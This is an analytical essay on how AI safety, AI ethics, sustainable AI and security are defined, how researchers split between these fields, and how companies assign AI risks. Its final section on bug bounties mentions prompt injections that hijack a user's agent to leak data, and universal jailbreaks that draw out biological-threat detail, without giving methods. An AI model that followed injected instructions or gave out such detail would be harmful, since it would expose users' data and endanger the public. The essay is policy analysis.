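In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists concentrated on the car's software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's human operator was also looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour after trips, although they could. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Better software might have prevented this death, but it would not have led managers to check operators more often.

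In Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example, the company released subscribers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Nothing malfunctioned, and the recommendations improved as Netflix wanted, but subscribers sued over the exposure of private information. Raji and Dobbe conclude that comparing results with the designer's intentions can miss harm to people who had no say in the design. They also count poorly paid data labelling, and the collection of millions of faces to train face recognition, as side effects of building AI.

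One sociotechnical view of AI safety covers people and organisations as well as machines. On this view, the people affected should help set safety requirements and have real ways of objecting. Who gets to decide is an ethical question, so ethics is part of safety from the start.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later applied the same approach to the first full International AI Safety Report. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and the organisation running it, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar argument and recommends senior posts for safety staff and incentives for employees who habitually criticise.

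A definition this broad can be hard to use, because a safety team responsible for wages, privacy and corporate power as well as braking distances may handle none of them well. The Uber case partly weakens this objection, since the missing measure was simple and somebody at the company could have taken it. But Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to make a point, so their paper can't show what share of AI failures have organisational causes.

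### Where safety gets its values

Another view is that ethics determines what is worth protecting and safety finds ways to protect it. Credo AI's glossary comes close to this view. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. One technical researcher said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that their own work assumed someone had already done it.

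AI ethics is hard to separate from AI safety because engineers make ethical choices too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages overall but 5% of those in one dialect. An engineer who looks only at the overall rate has accepted unequal treatment, perhaps without noticing. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that researchers still dispute how to organise and rank the mathematical criteria for "safety" and "fairness".

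The toxic speech filter also supports a third view, that safety is one ethical duty among several. Dobbe leans this way in calling safety a "core value". ISO and IEC, by contrast, cover ethical concerns in a separate report. Treating safety as one duty among several makes conflicts between duties easier to see. For example, a company that scans private chats for planned attacks protects strangers but reduces its users' privacy. If privacy counts as part of safety, the company can call the scanning "safer" without mentioning the loss of privacy.

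Harding and Kirk-Giannini could correctly reply that their definition still requires the company to weigh one harm against the other, although a single safety score would hide the result. A better objection is that keeping people safe can be a moral duty without making safety research a branch of ethics. Researchers who trace computations inside a model are no more doing ethics than engineers who test bridge cables are.

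### Does long-term risk distract from present harm?

Much of the rivalry between the AI safety and AI ethics communities is about timing. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) distinguishes AI safety, which is concerned mainly with the long-term results of misaligned AI, from research on fair machine learning, which deals with individual models and imperfect data. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two communities had become "often opposing camps" by 2023, and alignment was sometimes a third camp and sometimes part of either.

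Critics on the ethics side mainly object that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this objection. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that such talk encourages an international race to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it helps companies look responsible while facing less pressure over present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.

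But the argument can serve companies' interests too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention.

Some critics argue that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about extreme risks, break this argument into two steps. According to the first step, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, puts technology executives in charge of the debate, and shifts the focus of companies' public statements and politicians' bills to future AI. According to the second, these effects distract from present harms.

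They doubt both steps. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society.

These replies weaken the claim about investment more than the claim about attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that tested attention directly. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it does not show how ministers and funders behave. They have fixed budgets, whereas a member of the public can worry about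 two things at once. Britain's institute kept severe risks and dropped bias when it changed its name. This one case shows that an institution can make such a choice, but not that talk of extinction caused it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why we shouldn't care about both present and existential risks from AI. We should, but that doesn't tell a funder how to divide a budget. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is more useful because it argues that present systems may make existential risks worse. For instance, a recommendation system that spreads distrust of vaccines could make a future pandemic deadlier. Fixing that system would then address the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety, although many present harms have no such connection and still matter.

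Some people in AI safety complain that ethicists' recommendations are hard to put into practice. An engineer who is told to make a model "just" may not know what to change. This is true of some recommendations, but ethics researchers have also produced practical tools, including tests for bias and standard forms for documenting a model or dataset.

### 6,442 papers sorted by keyword

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split by who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

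Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety or ethics if it contained keywords from only that field's list, and as mixed if it contained keywords from both. They labelled authors based on their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within a community, and concluded that these collaborations were between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

The study's own labels contradict that conclusion. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed. An author labelled purely safety and one labelled purely ethics also cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have changed at least one of their labels. The links between the two communities must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side.

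The other published percentages support the same conclusion. Safety authors have 73.5% of their links with each other, and ethics authors have 68.2%. This implies that for every 100 links between safety authors, there are about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups. So 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, stay inside a community, which leaves no room for a mixed category.

The labels also make co-authors look alike. Two people who write all their papers together always share a label, so their link counts as evidence of insularity whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with a network whose author labels were randomly shuffled, but shuffling can give such pairs different labels, so the real network was almost certain to look more insular. A fairer check would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

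According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results rank authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. A few prolific people would connect almost any two groups in this network, so the concentration reveals little about safety and ethics. The warning that these connections are fragile has the same problem. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cuts the share to 50.8%, but with shuffled labels it falls to 47.5%.

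The number of co-authorship steps between researchers is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which suggests a tightly connected safety network beside a looser ethics one.

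The keywords may also misclassify papers. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could count as pure safety if it contained no ethics keyword.

### 3,555 papers scored by a language model

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it joins the concerns of both). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Nineteen papers were excluded because their full text was unavailable.

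| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores cannot show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper is counted as disengaged if it never mentions the other field, and 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions may leave out AI safety only because it is a different subject. The figure of 95.4% therefore shows that most papers keep to their own subject.

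"Coexistence" has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as pursuing separate agendas and mentioning the other side only rhetorically. But a paper scores 3 on integration only if it explicitly argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, which many readers would call bridging. Together, the two categories contain 131 papers, still under 4% of the total.

The scoring is uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, including 100 from the disengaged group. Their first scores agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's written explanations and changed their own scores where persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check. Misclassifying just 2% of the disengaged papers would affect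 about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging category.

The difference in confrontational papers is harder to dismiss, since 26 of the 32 come from the ethics collection. "Radical" may be too strong for some of them, because a paper can count as confrontational for arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that current systems lack.

Neither study can settle whether ethics is part of safety, because both sorted papers into the two categories before measuring anything. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that safety is about technical challenges and ethics is about social, moral and philosophical implications. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh went mostly by where a paper appeared or who wrote it, and deliberately set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach that fits the division worst. The studies suggest that few researchers work across the division, but this doesn't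 show that the two groups have separate aims. Surgeons who remove lung tumours, for example, seldom write papers with economists who study cigarette taxes, yet both are trying to reduce deaths from lung cancer.

### Problems that both fields work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety share many problems but often approach them differently. Researchers in both fields want AI systems to be more transparent. Ethics researchers ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers trace a model's internal workings to monitor or control it. Roytburg and Miller suggest using the safety researchers' methods for ethics work, by looking inside a model for the source of a bias.

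Both fields also study oversight. Ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable for a decision, while safety researchers tend to ask how people can supervise a system whose output is too complex or too large to check. A hospital using AI to read scans would need to answer both questions, because naming a responsible doctor achieves little if that doctor cannot tell when the system is wrong.

The fields overlap most directly on questions of values. Moral reasoning appears in about 31% of the bridging papers and 10% of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to the ethical question of whose values the model should follow. This fits the view that ethics supplies the values, but the confrontational papers contain arguments against that view, for example that it may be impossible to combine conflicting values into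 a single target.

The bridging papers barely address technical robustness. None of the 59 deals with resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Yet protections can interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical result that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Such tests would expose a conflict, but someone would still have to decide how much fairness to give up for jailbreak resistance, or the reverse.

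Roytburg and Miller also think the split harms policy, because safety reports neglect bias and ethics guidelines neglect catastrophic risks. They cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 as an example, but Dobbe notes that this edition did cover bias. Their criticism better fits the 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working on shared problems without merging the communities. They accept that separate groups can pursue different ideas, and that confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts as authoritative. One researcher Bo and colleagues interviewed similarly warned against expecting fields to "flatten their differences completely".

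### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most prominent attempt to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). A committee chaired by the AI researcher Stuart Russell began planning it in May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November, according to the CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation. The association now has more than 2,000 members. It promotes research on provably safe and ethical AI and campaigns for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

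People from the ethics side have roles in the association. Its committee on community includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate. However, much of the association's known funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation on the safety side, which recommended a grant of $1.85 million in February 2025 and listed another $1.95 million in a July 2026 notice.

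The association held its second conference in Paris in February 2026, as DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* records. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants through this conference, and 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area of research. Safety and ethics could still be separate communities, because people who attend a joint conference are probably more willing than most to mix, and because the survey's areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, which don't correspond neatly to safety and ethics.

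Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. Interviewees welcomed the joint venue but felt it still leaned towards safety because, as one put it, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said the attempts to bridge the two fields had been superficial and "didn't quite work this year".

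## Where does sustainable AI fit?

Sustainable AI overlaps with ethics and with the broadest definitions of safety, but standards bodies mostly cover it in separate documents, with separate measures. The term can mean either using AI to help the environment, for instance by running a power grid more efficiently, or reducing the damage AI itself does through the electricity, water and hardware it needs.

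In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) distinguished "AI for sustainability" from "sustainability of AI" and argued that nobody can achieve the first without addressing the second. For example, a model that saves 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a power grid increases total emissions if developing and running it emits 120 tonnes. Van Wynsberghe thought the sustainability of AI had received too little research and funding.

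Van Wynsberghe's full definition is much wider than either meaning. It covers "ecological integrity and social justice" and values such as privacy and fairness, so it includes much of AI ethics. Most writers use the term more narrowly. *Bridging the Gap* (2025, not the similarly titled paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) notes that in AI the word "sustainability" usually refers only to the environment.

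### Which meaning the standards use

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, addresses the sustainability of AI itself in its technical report TR 20226, *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025). The report covers AI hardware from mining and smelting to the disposal of abandoned devices. According to a note in ISO/IEC's summary, it does not identify ways for AI to improve environmental, social or economic outcomes, which is the other meaning of sustainable AI. Of the industry glossaries described earlier, only the AI Alliance's defines sustainability, and it also means the impact of AI itself.

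*Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers both meanings and includes a clause on the environmental benefits of using AI. It defines environmental sustainability as a state in which an ecosystem and its functions last for present and future generations, a definition taken from an ISO standard on ceramic tiles. Sustainability in this sense is a property of an ecosystem, whereas safety as ISO and NIST define it can be a property of a single machine.

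### Ethics, safety or a separate subject

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, treats the environment as an ethical matter. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Under the recommendation, governments should favour methods that use less energy and fewer resources, and assess AI's environmental impact throughout a system's life, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). The recommendation has one principle on sustainability and another on safety and security, which also mentions the safety of ecosystems, so the environment comes under both.

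Like UNESCO, van Wynsberghe places sustainable AI within AI ethics, and calls it the field's "third wave", after work on superintelligence and then on problems such as bias. The main reason to place it there is that somebody has to judge whether a use of AI justifies its environmental harm. Van Wynsberghe wants public and private institutions to create a "proportionality framework" for that judgement. Developers would also have to use software that predicts a training run's emissions, so they could stop a run that was going to exceed a limit.

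One of van Wynsberghe's examples is less convincing. It would forbid tuning large language models for recruitment because the environmental impact is too high for a task that is menial and ethically problematic. But an unfair recruitment tool would be just as unfair if it ran on solar power. The example also relies on a claim that refining a model has a greater environmental impact than training it initially. ISO/IEC's report, by contrast, lists using pretrained models among the ways to reduce AI's impact.

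Some definitions of safety include environmental harm. CeSIA's definition mentions the environment, and Guide 51 counts damage to it as harm. Carbon emissions are a safety matter by the direction criterion, because the harm passes from the system to its surroundings. They are hard to classify by intent. Data centre operators do not intend to warm the planet, but they know that their data centres emit carbon, so the emissions are neither an attack nor an accident.

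Sustainable AI fits the definitions of safety better than it fits the methods of safety engineering. Engineers assess whether the risk from a particular system is tolerable, but the emissions from one chatbot answer are certain and tiny. An assessor could reasonably pass each chatbot individually while total emissions kept growing. Local pollution is easier to assess this way. If a gas generator beside a data centre damages the neighbours' lungs, that is harm to health in the ordinary sense, although an inspector would probably blame the generator and not the AI.

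France has gone furthest in treating sustainable AI as a separate subject. In 2024, AFNOR, the French standards body, published a specification on "frugal AI", the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, which more than a hundred people helped write at the ecology ministry's initiative. The specification excludes social and ethical issues, though it acknowledges that they are sometimes closely entangled with environmental ones, and it refers readers to the responsible authorities for security. It also warns against presenting it as a French standard.

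AFNOR distinguishes frugality from efficiency. An efficient AI system uses fewer resources to reach a given result. A frugal service starts from the limit on resources, and may settle for a result that is merely good enough. AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an English summary, gives three conditions for a frugal service:

- The people responsible have shown that they need AI, and that a less energy-intensive solution would not meet the same objective.
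- The producer, provider and client all follow good environmental practice.
- They have questioned the intended uses beforehand, and those uses aim to stay within "planetary boundaries", which are scientific estimates of how much disruption the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can safely take.

If a hospital wants a chatbot to tell visitors when the wards are open, an efficient solution would be to use a smaller model, while a frugal one might be to post the hours on the door without using AI.

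Deciding what is good enough is partly an ethical judgement, even in a specification that excludes ethics. Ecolab, the ecology ministry's innovation laboratory, seems to accept this, since its *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* invites organisations to cite its list of frugal practices in their AI charters, including ethics charters.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions the environment several times but imposes few environmental duties. Its first article lists environmental protection with the fundamental rights it protects, which puts the environment closer to rights than to safety. The Act also counts serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident", but only if an incident or malfunction involving an AI system led to it, so emissions from a gas-powered data centre running as planned would not qualify.

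The EU AI Act's clearest sustainability duty is that providers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, although some open-source models are exempt. Providers must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but need not publish it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. For AI systems in general, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact.

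CEN and CENELEC's report mentions only voluntary assessment. It also calls the Act "upcoming" and refers to a draft, although the Act had entered into force six months before the report came out.

EU energy law has a separate reporting scheme for data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators must report energy and water use for the whole site, so the reports do not show how much of either was used for AI.

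### How to calculate a carbon score

The Software Carbon Intensity formula estimates how much carbon a piece of software emits each time someone uses it. The Linux Foundation wrote the original specification, and ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, published as ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024). The current text is in the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*. The formula is:

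SCI = (E × I + M) per R

- **E** is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. It should include power for hardware that the software has reserved but is not using.
- **I** is the carbon intensity of the local grid, meaning the grams of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, emitted for each kilowatt-hour.
- **M** is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware.
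- **R** is the unit of use, such as one user, one request or one training run.

The table applies the formula to a hospital chatbot, using invented numbers. In the first year, the chatbot reserves half of a server. Making and disposing of the server emits 1,460 kilograms of carbon, and the server lasts four years, or 1,460 days. That comes to 1 kilogram a day, and the chatbot's half is 500 grams. In the second year, the developers halve the computing that each answer needs, but staff ask four times as many questions, so the chatbot needs the whole server.

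| Invented figures, per day | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling (E) | 10 kWh | 20 kWh |
| Carbon intensity of the grid (I) | 400 g per kWh | 400 g per kWh |
| Emissions from electricity (E × I) | 4,000 g | 8,000 g |
| Share of hardware emissions (M) | 500 g | 1,000 g |
| Total emissions | 4,500 g | 9,000 g |
| Answers given (R) | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Score | 0.5 g per answer | 0.25 g per answer |

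The chatbot's score has halved, but its carbon emissions have doubled. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges this limit and describes the result as "a score rather than a total". In AFNOR's terms, the chatbot has become more efficient but not more frugal.

The score also depends on what the hospital counts. The table leaves out training. If training the model emitted 3,285 kilograms and the hospital spread this over the first year's 3,285,000 answers, it would add 1 gram per answer and triple the score. The specification requires a calculation to include everything that contributes significantly to the software's operation, and lists training among the things this may cover, so two teams could reasonably disagree about whether to include it. An AI extension from the Green Software Foundation addresses this by requiring both a provider score, which covers developing, training and deploying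 the model, and a consumer score, which covers using and monitoring it.

Another disagreement is over which intensity figure to use for the grid. The average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. The marginal intensity covers only the power stations that respond when demand rises, which may be much dirtier or cleaner than the average. The contents page of ISO/IEC's 2024 edition refers to marginal intensity, whereas the foundation's current text allows either. Anyone comparing two scores therefore needs to know which figure each one used.

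Under the formula, a company can lower its score only by cutting actual emissions, not by buying carbon credits or renewable energy certificates. A chatbot that runs on a coal-heavy grid keeps a high score even if its owner advertises "100% renewable" power.

### What the score leaves out

The formula counts greenhouse gases but not water, toxic waste or damage from mining. Some data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which can save electricity, so switching to that method could improve a chatbot's carbon score while depleting the local water supply. ISO/IEC's report on AI has separate measures for water use and for hazards from materials, and AFNOR's indicators include water, fine particles and the depletion of natural resources. Combining water use and carbon emissions into a single score requires deciding how much weight to give each.

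Total use is also growing in practice, as in the invented example. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling rapidly. Yet the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work.

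The IEA's newer forecast is that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If electricity use doubles and total emissions rise by 70%, each kilowatt-hour will produce about 15% less CO₂ on average. Emissions will also depend on location. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of US data centres' electricity in 2030, and renewable sources to supply around 70% in the EU.

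Some of the growth may come from efficiency itself, because people use a service more when it is cheaper or more convenient. AFNOR calls this a direct rebound effect. For example, the hospital's staff might have asked more questions because the improved chatbot answered faster. AFNOR asks organisations to describe such effects in words, since they are hard to measure.

### Should safety include it?

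Safety and security glossaries probably omit sustainable AI for several reasons. Security specialists look for attackers, and ordinary electricity use involves none. Safety specialists often look for failures, but AI uses electricity and water even when it works as intended. A writer may also leave the subject out because other documents cover it. The omission also occurs outside these fields. ISO/IEC's report notes that an OECD project on measuring national AI computing capacity did not consider environmental sustainability in its charter.

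The case for including the environment in AI safety is that pollution and climate change hurt people. Losing a home to a flood is just as harmful whether the cause was a malfunction or a foreseeable by-product of an AI system. Excluding such harm could also make it misleading to call a system "safe" when it injures people who never use it.

But a broad definition of AI safety does not guarantee that safety bodies will work on environmental harm. Britain's AI Safety Institute left it out of its 2023 plan even though the government defined safety broadly, and the International AI Safety Report dropped the subject in 2026. Treating sustainable AI as a separate subject makes it less likely to be neglected when a safety body narrows its focus.

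Sustainable AI also needs different skills and measures from the other three fields. Someone who can find a jailbreak may know nothing about cooling systems or the carbon intensity of a power grid. The people who can reduce emissions are often those who choose a data centre's site, buy its electricity or decide how long to keep its servers, and they have little control over a chatbot's medical advice.

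These reasons justify measuring environmental harm separately, but not leaving it out of decisions about safety. Safety and security measures use electricity too, and the Green Software Foundation lists monitoring, testing, backup and spare capacity among the things a carbon score may have to include. Suppose the hospital adds a second model that checks every dose the chatbot suggests, using another 2.25 kilowatt-hours a day. In the first year of the invented example, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 grams per answer, not counting extra hardware. Preventing an overdose is almost certainly worth a tenth of a gram of carbon per answer, but a manager with only a carbon target would see the check as making the system worse.

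## Which team owns which risk?

A company's definition of AI safety or AI security can determine which team receives a problem, but no definition requires a company to have separate teams. The main international standard on managing AI lets each organisation decide how to divide the work. Bug bounty rules show that AI companies divide it differently, and surveys suggest that privacy and legal departments lead AI governance far more often than ethics or security departments. In 2026, a series of incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, crossed several of these boundaries.

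### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard requires top management to assign responsibility for making the system conform to the standard and for reporting on its performance. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept whatever risk remains. These managers are the standard's closest equivalent to risk owners, the people who answer for how an organisation treats a given risk.

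The standard requires organisations to allocate roles "according to the needs of the organization", but it does not require a safety, ethics or security team. Its guidance lists twelve areas that can require defined roles, with separate entries for security, safety and privacy. The list omits ethics, fairness and environmental impact, although another annex includes fairness and environmental impact among an organisation's possible objectives. A company that copied the twelve areas into its job descriptions could therefore have a fairness objective that nobody is responsible for. But the twelve areas are only examples, and companies do not have to justify departing from the guidance.

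Organisations also choose how to define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it broadly as the "effect of uncertainty" but allows narrower definitions, such as the one in Guide 51. Suppose a hospital makes its patient safety officer responsible for "AI safety". Under the broad British definition of 2023, the officer would be responsible for an unfair recruitment tool, but under Guide 51 the tool would probably fall outside the officer's job. The hospital could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 either way, as long as it assessed the risk and made somebody responsible for it.

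One control in the standard requires an organisation to make sure that responsibilities are divided between itself, its suppliers, its customers and other third parties. Another requires a process for reporting concerns. According to the guidance, this process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, have qualified staff with the power to investigate, and protect people from reprisals. An organisation can use an existing reporting channel, so it does not need separate ones for safety and security.

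ISO/IEC 42001 shares a structure with comparable standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), privacy (ISO/IEC 27701) and quality (ISO 9001) so that an organisation can run them together. An informative annex to ISO/IEC 42001 advises managing safety, security, privacy and environmental impact "holistically and not separately for AI and the other components". If the hospital followed this advice, its existing security department would protect the chatbot along with the rest of the network.

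### Teams inside AI companies

Companies' public documents mostly name their teams in passing. At Anthropic, an organisation called Safeguards handles misuse. It includes a Threat Intelligence team that investigates real cases, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The name "Safeguards" uses neither "safety" nor "security", and definitions differ on which of the two covers misuse. The British definitions of 2023 would make AI-orchestrated espionage a safety problem, whereas Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security.

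Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other groups. A security team leads the defence of the company's own systems. An alignment training team works with specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. Other teams check those tasks for flaws and monitor training. If a model misbehaves, the alignment staff would want to know why, Safeguards would want to know how to block it, and the security team would want to know what the model could access.

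Microsoft sends more kinds of reports to a single team. The Microsoft Security Response Center handles security flaws and most complaints about harmful or unfair output. Microsoft describes such output as a departure from its Responsible AI Principles, which come largely from ethics.

None of these documents assigns energy use or emissions to a team. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 lists the environmental impact of hardware under computing resources, alongside server location and processing power, which suggests that infrastructure staff own this risk.

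### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Its rules are good evidence of how a company divides risks, because the company must decide in advance which reports to pay for and where to send the others. Early in 2025, soon after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* listed bounty priorities among the signals to watch for how companies would treat safety and security.

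OpenAI once excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty programme. In its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programmes, it explained that these issues "do not fit well" because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. OpenAI (2025) also excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in its policy on public records of security vulnerabilities.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for serious risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. Under the British definitions of 2023, the hijacking and the leaks would count as security issues. Reports of access to features or data beyond a user's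 permissions belong in OpenAI's security bounty. Staff may move reports between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership".

Ordinary jailbreaks are outside the Safety Bug Bounty, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks through several routes. In May 2026 it limited its security bounty to infrastructure and code, and asked people to email jailbreaks and other safety issues to an address for model bugs. Its disclosure policy and its page on voluntary commitments give a different address, for user safety. Both may lead to the same staff, but an outsider cannot tell. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate bounty of up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many prompts and draws out detailed information about biological threats.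 Whether a jailbreak earns money therefore depends on its reach and danger, regardless of whether it is called a safety or a security issue.

Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws, but classifies content problems only as in or out of scope. A prompt injection that steals another user's data without the victim clicking anything is rated "critical". A biased system has no rating, so the published scheme offers no way to compare its seriousness with that of the theft. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for qualifying security flaws and typically nothing for content issues. Researchers can still submit content issues through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Reports of child sexual abuse material have to go elsewhere, and reports of flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI, even when the model runs inside a Microsoft product.

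The table compares where four kinds of report would go.

| Report | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding flaw exposes customers' data | Security bounty | Security bounty | Security, with a severity rating |
| Hidden instructions make an agent leak a user's data | Safety bounty | Not mentioned in the security bounty's rules | Security, rated critical or important |
| An ordinary jailbreak | Outside the safety bounty | Email, or the separate bounty if it is universal | Content issue, usually unpaid |
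| Unfair output | Not listed; considered case by case if it leads directly to harm | Outside the security bounty | Content issue, under "fairness" |

Google's October 2025 AI bug bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. Google asks people to report these through the product itself. But a single panel now reviews both abuse and security reports and pays the highest reward available under either category, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

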